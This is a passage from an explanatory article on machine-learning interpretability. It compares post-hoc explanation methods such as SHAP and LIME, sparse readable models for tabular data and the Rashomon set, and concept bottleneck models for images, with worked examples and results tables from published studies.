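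The method could instead fill the gap only with values that fit the remaining features. If x₂ is 1, then x₁ must also be 1, and the artefact disappears. With an average output of 0, SHAP now gives each feature a score of ½. But it would give the same scores to the model f = x₁, which does not use x₂. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this version of SHAP can give large scores to irrelevant features. A user has to choose between testing the model on impossible records and crediting features that the model may not use.

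The same difficulty affects tests of explanations. Binder and colleagues call images with covered regions "outlier-like", and they fill each region from a blurred copy of the photograph to reduce the problem. Krishna and colleagues describe another remedy, retraining the model with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest. Retraining gives the model examples that lack those features, but it produces a new model, which may rely on different features from the original.

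Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, use the term "explanatory inversion" for explanations that justify an output after the fact instead of tracing how the input led to it. In one test, they trained a model to classify shapes and then, only at test time, added a bright pixel to the corner of every image in one class. The model had never learned to use this pixel, so they expected a good explanation to ignore it, but several methods marked it as important. The researchers report that LIME and SHAP are prone to such errors on tabular data, images and text.

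They measure inversion with the score

√[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the model's output. F is the average effect of blanking a feature, weighted by the features' scores. Zero is meant to be the best value and 1 the worst. The proposed remedy is to change each feature slightly, without changing the prediction, and check whether its score stays stable. On artificial data, this reduced inversion by an average of 1.8%.

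The misplaced credit is a real concern, but the score may not measure it well. An occlusion score is by definition a change in output, so R can penalise a method for doing what it should. Tan and colleagues are also inconsistent about R. They write that a high value means less inversion, but under their formula it means more. F depends on the model as well as the explanation. If blanking any feature lowers a probability by 0.1, F can't exceed 0.1 however accurate the scores are. A network trained without bright corner pixels may still react to one, so showing that the credit is wrong requires running the network with and without the pixel.

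### Faults that explanations found and missed

Post-hoc methods have also had clear successes. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify a review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should include. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average.

The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?" used a deliberately bad classifier of huskies and wolves. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them.

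| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The group was small, and there was no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs twice. Still, the change was large, and the explanation identified the right fault.

Another of their cases involved a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity scored 94.0% on its test set but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. It had relied on message headers and authors' names. A version trained without many of these clues scored 88.6% on the original test set and 69.0% on the websites. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both versions could usually pick the one that did better on the websites, even though its test accuracy was lower.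 Other workers used the explanations to choose words to remove, and three rounds of removal, which took under 11 minutes in total, made the classifier much better on the websites.

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that experiments with image classifiers have confirmed that saliency maps are useful for detecting bias. Two studies found the maps helpful for predicting whether a classifier would be right, and two did not.

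In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault and compared up to 15 attribution methods. For the first fault, every bird in the training images appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. They also asked 54 people to rate dog-breed classifiers as quality testers would, using maps from gradient saliency, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

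| Fault | What the maps showed | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Background gives away the class | Most methods highlighted the background | Many had doubts, but some still recommended the model |
| 10% of training labels are wrong | Maps for mislabelled examples looked much as they did with correct labels | Rejected the model, mainly because of its predictions |
| Weights reset by accident | Guided backpropagation and similar methods missed changes in the upper layers | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
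| Inputs of an unfamiliar kind | Maps often looked normal, though the pixel rankings usually differed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for the background model was 2 with gradient saliency or SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. A map can therefore highlight the right region without leading people to the right decision. Predictions of dog breeds may also be unusually easy to check, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on the maps when they don't know the subject.

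A planted fault is a fair test of an explanation method only if the model uses the fault. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) ensures this by reassigning labels so that the original features predict them less well, then adding a visible mark that predicts the new labels. The absence of a mark can also be evidence for a class, so a method that highlights the place where a mark would have been is not necessarily wrong.

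The snow in the husky experiment is easy to see and suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts that the user didn't know to look for. They tested feature attribution, concept activation and the ranking of training examples by influence, and found all three ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution methods also pointed to shortcuts that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Both papers concern accidental faults, but a model's builder can also make post-hoc explanations mislead on purpose.

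## Can a sparse model match a black box on tabular data?

Rudin's case for replacing black boxes fails if readable models predict much worse. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on tabular data, where each row is a person or an event and each column has a meaning. One way to get a short model is to include its length in the training goal. Rudin proposes searching for the model that minimises

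error + λ × size

Error is the share of training records that the model misclassifies. Size is the number of rules in a list, leaves in a tree or terms in a score. λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up to make the model one unit smaller. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point.

Suppose one rule list has 5 rules and an error of 30%, and another has 20 rules and an error of 28%. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, the first scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the second scores 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48. The shorter list has the lower score, which is better, because the 15 extra rules remove only two percentage points of error. The longer list would score lower only if λ were below 0.02/15, or about 0.0013. The analyst has to decide how much accuracy a shorter model is worth, because that can't be determined from the data.

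### Finding the best rule list or tree

Finding the list with the lowest score is hard, even though scoring any one list is easy. With 100 yes/no conditions to choose from, there are about 578 billion lists of five one-condition rules, and a sixth rule multiplies that number by 190. Finding the best decision tree of a limited size is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset.

Older programs, such as CART from 1984, avoid the problem by building a tree greedily. They split the records on the condition that most improves the tree at that step, then repeat the process in each group. This can fail when two features matter only together. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations of the conditions are equally common. Neither condition predicts anything by itself, so a greedy program has no basis for splitting on either, although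 a tree with four leaves would predict the outcome perfectly. Rudin writes that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy.

CORELS, the program that produced the three-rule list for reoffending, uses lower bounds to prove that its list is the best. Later rules in a list can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35, and the search reaches four opening rules that already misclassify 32% of the records. Every list that begins with those rules scores at least 0.32 plus a penalty of 0.01 for each of the four rules, or 0.36, so the program can discard them all without evaluating them. It can also skip any list with more than 35 rules, which would score above 0.35 even if it made no mistakes. Once the program has evaluated or discarded every possible list, the best one found must be optimal. According to Rudin, this took under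 a minute on the Broward County data.

Programs for optimal trees also use bounds, and *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes two other shortcuts. After a question has divided the records into two groups, the program can find the best subtree for each group separately. It can also store each subtree and reuse it when the same group comes up again. Asking "under 26?" and then "any prior arrests?" leaves the same people as asking in reverse order, so the program needs to find that group's best subtree only once. The first optimal methods could handle a few hundred records, while current ones can handle hundreds of thousands.

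A proof of optimality covers only the training data, so researchers must still check whether optimal trees do better on new records. Some early work reported that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy trees. Van der Linden and colleagues compared the two on 109 real datasets and concluded that this holds only when both have the same depth limit. Without a limit, greedy trees approach or exceed the accuracy of optimal trees but remain larger. The researchers also found that optimal trees were less prone to overfitting, provided that the analyst tuned the size limit properly.

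*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports a similar result from 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes. GOSDT, which uses exact search to find an optimal tree, predicted slightly worse than greedy trees of at most six levels and took about 100 times as long to train, but its trees were much smaller. Exact search therefore mainly produces smaller trees, with little or no gain in accuracy.

### Scoring systems and additive models

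A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are whole numbers, so a person can add up the points by hand. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when the Burgess model gave people on parole points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Rudin's paper includes a modern example that a program called RiskSLIM derived from data. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release:

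| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. The total is 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. The same record gives a 30-year-old a risk of 50.0% and a 45-year-old a risk of 26.9%. These percentages follow the formula

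risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, or about 2.7.

RiskSLIM minimises a version of the same objective. It replaces the share of misclassified records with the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and it measures size by the number of non-zero weights. Each weight must be a whole number from −10 to 10, so with 20 candidate features there are 21²⁰ possible systems, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights is easier, but Rudin writes that this tends to lose accuracy. RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly the best system within a few minutes if the number of features is moderate, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand.

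An additive model can be readable without being sparse. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, define it as a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_p(x_p)

The lender's formula is an additive model in which every function is a straight line. An additive model with curves can express much more. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of age, which should lower the predicted risk of reoffending for a while and then level off. A straight line can't represent that pattern. Even with 40 features, a reader can plot each curve and see what that feature contributes, although nobody could keep all 40 in mind.

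A plain additive model can't represent interactions between features, such as the product x₁ · x₂. Some versions therefore add terms for selected pairs of features. The best known is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small trees.

### How large are the gaps in accuracy?

The answer depends heavily on the dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) compared two familiar readable models with several black boxes on seven datasets. For each class, the F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class's cases that the model finds. The table reports macro F1, which is the average of these scores across classes. The last column is the highest black-box score minus the highest readable-model score.

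| Dataset | XGBoost | Neural network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.645 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| CH | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.601 | 0.016 |
| AD | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.028 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.358 | 0.042 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.476 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 0.190 |

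The gap between XGBoost and the decision tree is between 0.015 and 0.042 on five of the seven datasets. On the other two, replacing XGBoost with a decision tree would seriously reduce performance. The choice of readable model also matters. On CA, the decision tree scores 0.932 and logistic regression 0.358, so someone who tried only logistic regression would wrongly conclude that the task needs a black box. These trees weren't necessarily short, and a tree small enough to read might do worse.

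Better readable models narrow the gap on some tasks. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports results on data that the American credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition. Contestants had to use a black box to predict who would default on a loan, and then explain the model. The organisers did not expect anyone to find an accurate readable model.

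| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Additive model in two layers | 73.8% |
| Sparse additive model with 11 features | 72.4% |
| Optimal tree with 7 leaves | about 72% |

The accuracy of most of these models varied by about 2 points between test samples, so the ranking means little. But no black box was clearly more accurate than a tree with seven leaves, which GOSDT found in 8.1 seconds. The two-layer model combines related features into subscores, such as one for missed payments, and then combines the subscores.

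Additive models have the broadest support. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model, came out ahead overall. Most of the other methods had overlapping results on yes-or-no outcomes, but the differences were much clearer on numeric outcomes, where linear models were among the weakest.

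That study also shows where sparsity reduces accuracy. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did about as well as EBM at predicting numbers, but it did relatively worse on larger datasets. The researchers think its penalty on long formulas was too strict for it to capture finer patterns. In contrast, LASSO, which drops features from a linear model, did not predict significantly worse than the full linear model.

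The best evidence for rule lists and scoring systems comes from predicting reoffending. The three-rule list matched COMPAS, but that is a modest standard. Rudin also reports that standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate across several definitions of reoffending and many types of crime. These results cover only one kind of problem, so they don't show how well a short rule list would do on other tabular data.

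Most of these comparisons used boosted trees as the standard to beat, a standard that is now out of date. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that ranks methods on 51 tabular datasets. In that first report, tuned combinations of LightGBM models, another kind of boosted tree, ranked near the top. By October 2026 they ranked 25th of 99 methods, according to *TabAbax* (2026). Many of the methods above them are foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of other tables, often artificial ones. Such a model takes the labelled records of a new table as part of its input and predicts the labels of the other records without further training.

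The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a default random forest is fixed at 1,000 and that the difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that one method beats the other. TabFM, a foundation model from Google, is rated 1,781 and a tuned combination of XGBoost models is rated 1,359, so by the usual Elo formula TabFM should win on about 92% of datasets. On a broader benchmark of 142 datasets, the ratings are closer, at 1,274 and 1,113, which gives TabFM about a 72% chance.

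A rating reflects how often a method wins, but not by how much. *TabAbax* also reports each method's average distance from the best method on each dataset, which is about 18% for XGBoost and 7% for TabFM. These are percentages of the method's own error, so if XGBoost had an error of 10%, the best method's error would typically be about 2 percentage points lower. A readable model that only equals boosted trees may therefore now be a few points behind the best black box. On many tasks, being able to check the model would still be worth that loss of accuracy, but a lender that decides a million applications would make 10,000 more mistakes for every percentage point it lost.

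### Why simple and accurate models often exist

Formally, a model f of a given kind belongs to the Rashomon set if

error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

If θ is 0.01, the set includes all the models within one percentage point of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, spell out why a large set is likely to contain a simple model:

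1. Suppose many complicated models are accurate, including some model together with all the models that differ from it only slightly.
2. Suppose also that every complicated model has a simple model close to it. A short tree can often approximate a deep one, for example.
3. Then at least one simple model lies within that group of accurate models, so it is accurate too.

The argument depends heavily on its second step, which fails if no short model comes close to the complicated ones. The argument also uses "simple" in a mathematical sense, so a tree of depth 7 counts as simpler than one of depth 20 even though it can still have 128 leaves.

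Measuring the Rashomon set directly is often difficult, so Semenova and colleagues propose an easier test, which is to run several standard methods and compare their accuracy on new data. If a random forest, a neural network and a linear model all have similar accuracy, the set is probably large, and searching for a readable model is worth the effort. The FICO results fit this pattern.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trace large Rashomon sets to noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if the recorded features don't fully determine it. Two people with identical records may leave prison on the same day, and only one may find a job. Take a model that is wrong on 10% of cases, and suppose that chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The model's error becomes

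0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26

When a model's error rate rises from 10% to 26%, the variance of its errors rises from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. On a sample of 1,000 records, the typical random error in its measured accuracy grows from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. This makes it harder to tell which of two models is better, and easier to choose a complicated model that has only fitted the noise. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this and switch to simpler models, a larger share of which are close to the best.

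Semenova and colleagues tested parts of this explanation. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on records left out of its training, selected shallower trees. On 12 datasets, the number of good trees usually grew as they reversed more of the outcomes, up to 25%. They acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental and that their results cover only certain measures of error.

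Rudin retells an early practical example from credit scoring. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied to Breiman's claim that accuracy usually requires complexity. Hoadley reported that his models with 27 to 36 features had all performed equally well on the test data, and that his additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception.

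The argument fails when outcomes follow a complicated function without noise, because few models then perform nearly as well as the best one, and the simple ones may all do much worse. Rudin and colleagues point out that imitating a black box is this kind of problem. The black box always gives the same output for the same input, so the surrogate has to reproduce a complicated function, including any noise the black box fitted in training. A short model trained on the real outcomes doesn't have to copy that function or its noise. So a seven-leaf tree can predict loan defaults as well as boosted trees do and still explain those boosted trees poorly.

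Rudin goes further in the 2025 paper, writing that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and can't. The success of tabular foundation models makes that hard to accept for tabular data in general, though it may still hold for the noisiest datasets. *TabAbax* warns that its model may do worse on data with weak signals and a lot of noise, partly because its developers filtered such problems out of its training data, and adds that many real datasets are like this.

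### Why equal accuracy may not be enough

If every model gets about 72% on the FICO data, the features may not contain enough information to do better. Rudin and colleagues describe the applicants as a particularly difficult group with a high risk of default. The tie shows that a lender using those 23 features gains nothing from a black box, but a seven-leaf tree might not match one if the lender also had every applicant's full transaction history.

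The choice of datasets can also exaggerate the performance gap between sparse models and black boxes. Rudin and colleagues note that some researchers had to assemble special collections of "hard" datasets because the methods so rarely performed differently on ordinary ones. Averaging results over such a collection would overstate the benefit of a black box for a typical user. Running both kinds of model on the user's own data is the only reliable check for a particular decision.

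Sparse models can also be unstable, but in a different sense from the explanations discussed so far, in that a small change in the *training data* may produce a different model. Suppose two features are nearly identical, such as the number of missed payments and the number of months in arrears. Because each term adds to the penalty, a sparse model will usually keep only one. If a rule based on missed payments makes 280 mistakes on the training records and a rule based on arrears makes 281, the search selects missed payments. Two more records could reverse the choice. Predictions would barely change, but every applicant refused under that rule would get a different reason.

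Rudin acknowledges that this happens when there are many good models, but doesn't think it is necessarily bad, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. It is still a problem for anyone who treats the model as a finding about the world, since arrears could be missing from the list and still be related to default.

Different kinds of model can differ even more in how much they rely on each feature. Rudin and colleagues measured this reliance for each FICO model by shuffling a feature's values among the applicants and dividing the model's loss after shuffling by its loss before. A ratio of 1.00 means the model doesn't rely on the feature.

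| Model | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Additive model in two layers | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Logistic regression relies heavily on the share of their revolving credit (such as credit-card limits) that people have used, while the additive model hardly uses this feature. Both models are readable and about equally accurate. In a 2001 passage that Rudin quotes, Breiman objected that two statisticians can fit the same data well and arrive at "different pictures of nature's mechanism". Each model's explanation is faithful to its own computation, but neither can be taken as *the* reason why people default.

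One response is to compute the whole Rashomon set instead of a single model. The TreeFARMS program can list every good sparse tree for a dataset, and researchers have used it to display the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data. An analyst can then see whether a feature matters in nearly all the good models or in only a few, and can look for a tree that is fairer or one in which more prior offences never lower the predicted risk. Listing all the good trees takes much more computation than finding one, but usually only minutes for problems of moderate size.

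Having so many models to choose from also lets an organisation pick the tree whose reasons sound most acceptable, even if others are just as accurate. The choice affects people as well as explanations, because equally accurate models can make mistakes on different cases. A lender could refuse an applicant under one tree and approve the same applicant under another, and the trees' overall accuracy would give it no basis for choosing between them.

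## How can a classifier reason through a few named concepts?

A short rule list works on a table because every column already means something. In photographs, the same pixel can show a wing in one picture and the sky in the next, so a short rule about its brightness would be useless. To use a readable model on images, a developer first has to turn the pixels into properties that people can name.

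A concept bottleneck model does this in two stages. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a simple way to build one from an ordinary neural network. The first stage, g, takes the image x and gives every concept a score. The second stage, f, turns those scores into an answer:

answer = f(g(x))

The concept scores are a bottleneck because f never receives the image, so everything that reaches the answer has to pass through them.

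Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs using 112 yes/no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists already use for grading, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

### One bird, step by step

Suppose a model classifies a photograph of an American goldfinch with its wings in shadow. The model has only three concepts and two species, and all the numbers in this example are invented. The first stage gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. For each species, the second stage multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

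| Concept | Score | Goldfinch: weight and product | Yellow warbler: weight and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.9 | 2 → 1.8 | 4 → 3.6 |
| Black wings | 0.2 | 3 → 0.6 | −2 → −0.4 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.3 | 1 → 0.3 | −1 → −0.3 |
| Total | | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The model predicts "yellow warbler", with a probability of 55% if a softmax is applied to the totals. A birdwatcher who reads the table can see that the score for black wings is too low and change it to 1. The goldfinch's total then rises to 5.1 and the warbler's falls to 1.3, so the prediction changes to "goldfinch", with a probability of 98%. The birdwatcher can make this correction from the colour of the wings without knowing the species.

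### Two losses and three ways to train

Training needs images labelled with both the right answer and the right concepts. One loss measures the errors in the concept scores, and another measures the errors in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- **Independent:** train g to predict the concepts from the image, and separately train f to predict the answer from the *true* concepts. The two stages meet only when the model is in use.
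- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on the scores that g produces, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** train both stages at once to minimise answer loss + λ × concept loss.

In joint training, a small λ lets the network distort the concept scores if that helps it predict the answer. With λ close to zero, the model is an ordinary black box.

| Training | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts | Typical error in X-ray grade |
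|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its figure for bird concepts comes from probes trained afterwards on its activations. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the concepts are the ones that define the grade. It made the bird models less accurate, although joint training recovered most of the loss. With 112 concepts, a concept error of 3.4% means nearly four wrong concepts per photograph.

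The bottleneck also reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63% of test images, and the joint model in 48%. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds in training. The background was therefore a less useful clue to the concept than to the species.

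### Correcting a concept

To measure how much corrections help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true labels and ran the second stage again. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. No radiologists or birdwatchers took part, and the bird results assume an expert who never makes a mistake.

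Corrections worked best in the independent models, because their second stage had learned from true concepts. The second stage of a sequential or joint model has learned from predicted scores, so a true value may be an unusual input for it. The validity condition of Madsen and colleagues therefore also applies to these explainable-by-design models. In one joint X-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse.

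In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives raw scores with no fixed maximum, so no obvious number means "yes". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues set its score to the 95th percentile of its training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Converting the scores to probabilities before passing them to f made corrections more effective but raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

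Correcting one concept's score also leaves related scores unchanged, even if the correction makes them implausible. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a later design that represents the correlations between concepts with a multivariate normal distribution, so correcting one score can adjust the others.

Correcting a concept score changes only the model's record of the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate, but that doesn't mean reducing the swelling would improve the knee.

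### Where the concepts come from

The bird and X-ray datasets came with concept labels made by people, which are expensive and can be noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote. If most photographs of crows were marked "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. This removes careless mistakes, but it also applies the label to photographs where the crow's wings are out of view.

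Many later models avoid hand labelling by using two other models. A language model suggests concepts for each class, and an image-text model such as CLIP estimates how well each suggestion fits each picture. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length, and its training makes the lists similar when a phrase describes an image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, write the concept score as a product of the two lists:

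score = E_image(x) · E_text(concept)

A developer can add a concept by typing a phrase, and some of these models have thousands of concepts. But when a language model suggests the concepts, it may include properties that no picture can show. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found "warm to the touch" among the concepts suggested for photographs of skin lesions.

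Another approach is to look for concepts that a trained network already uses. DN-CBM, the model from *Discover-then-Name* (2024), does this by applying a sparse autoencoder to CLIP. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the procedure. The autoencoder trains on a large set of unlabelled images and learns to rebuild CLIP's image activations from a few active features. Each feature has a direction in CLIP's space, and DN-CBM names the feature after the phrase whose text embedding is closest to that direction. The developer then freezes the features and trains one linear classifier for each new task.

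The accuracy of the names depends on that match. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) warn that a single similarity comparison can miss a concept's boundaries. They prefer to have an automated agent test a proposed name by generating or editing images, for example to see whether a feature responds to a colour or a shape. This is impractical for thousands of features but feasible for a few dozen.

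### The Mechanistic CBM pipeline

De Santis and colleagues extended this approach to networks other than CLIP. Their Mechanistic CBM starts from a trained image classifier and rebuilds it as a concept bottleneck model:

1. **Find features.** Run the training images through the classifier, record its activations a, and train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce them as â from a list of feature strengths h. The training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero.
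2. **Prune.** Remove features that never or hardly ever become active, as long as this has almost no effect on the classifier's predictions.
3. **Name.** For each remaining feature, show the multimodal language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Ask for a short description that doesn't name a class.
4. **Merge.** Combine features whose names mean almost the same thing.
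5. **Label.** Ask GPT-4.1 whether each concept is present in up to 1,000 images, shown 25 at a time. About half of these images activate the feature, and some of the others are chosen to look similar to those.
6. **Train the concept layer.** Teach a new layer to predict these labels from the original classifier's activations, ignoring any image that has no label for the concept.
7. **Train the answer.** Fit a sparse linear classifier from the concept scores to the classes.

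DN-CBM names the autoencoder's features and uses them directly. De Santis and colleagues instead train a new detector for each named concept (steps 5 and 6), because they consider a name "only a hypothesis" about what a feature does. If GPT-4.1 calls a feature "striped fur" but the feature also responds to window blinds, the new labels should mark the blinds as negative examples.

Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. The explanations can be specific. In the ImageNet model, modems and radios share concepts for ports and antennas, while indicator lights are evidence for a modem and control knobs for a radio. In one image, the skin-image model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and misclassified the image as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Setting that one concept to zero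 corrected the prediction.

The naming step also makes mistakes. For ordinary moles, the pipeline produced some concepts about skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole slightly changed its appearance, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted this.

### A few concepts for the whole task

Even if every concept has a name, nobody can follow an answer that adds up 2,648 of them. One remedy is to make the final layer sparse. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this for ordinary networks, whose last step is already a weighted sum of features. They kept the features and refitted the weights β with a penalty called the elastic net:

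prediction error + λ × [ (1 − α) × ½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ]

‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so weights that contribute little end up at exactly zero. ‖β‖₂², the sum of the squared weights, tends to spread weight over features that carry similar information. Raising λ removes more features. The solver fits a series of models, from one with no features to one with all of them, and the developer picks one in between.

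For ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate model, compared with 2,048 in the original. Across 1,000 classes, that cuts the number of weights from about two million to 20,000. In the version that Wong and colleagues studied further, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. It fell more on a task with ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

Showing people only the largest weights of the original layer, instead of using a sparse one, can be very misleading. One film-review classifier was 92% accurate in full, but only 53% accurate, close to guessing, when its original layer used just the top five features per class. With the sparse layer, accuracy was 90% both with all the features and with only the top five.

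The sparse layers also made the networks easier for people to predict. Wong and colleagues showed online workers pictures of five features that a model used for an unnamed class, then asked which of three photographs the model would match best to that class. The workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% for guessing.

In another test, the researchers examined a toxic-comment classifier that had been retrained to stop treating the names of religions and other groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse version showed that the retrained classifier treated these names as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to an insult sometimes made the classifier accept it. These networks had no named concepts, so the researchers had to interpret each feature with post-hoc methods, including LIME. Many concept bottleneck models,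 including the Mechanistic CBM, now use the same penalty on top of named concepts.

### A few concepts for each input

A sparse final layer limits the number of concepts each class uses, but different classes use different concepts. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, counted the concepts that affected any class's score for a given image. In Label-free CBM, a popular model whose concepts come from a language model, an average of 4,238 of the 4,521 concepts did so for each ImageNet image. Most were irrelevant to the image but still counted because their own scores were rarely exactly zero.

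Gates limit the classifier to a few concepts by switching each concept on or off for each image. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives every concept a variable z that is either 0 or 1, and only the concepts with z = 1 reach the classifier. Training can't easily adjust a variable that has no values between 0 and 1, so Panousis and Marcos compare three substitutes. In each, a learned layer computes a number φ for every concept from the image, and the function σ maps φ to a value between 0 and 1.

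- **The ℓ₁ gate** is z = σ(φ), a dimmer that can approach zero but never reach it.
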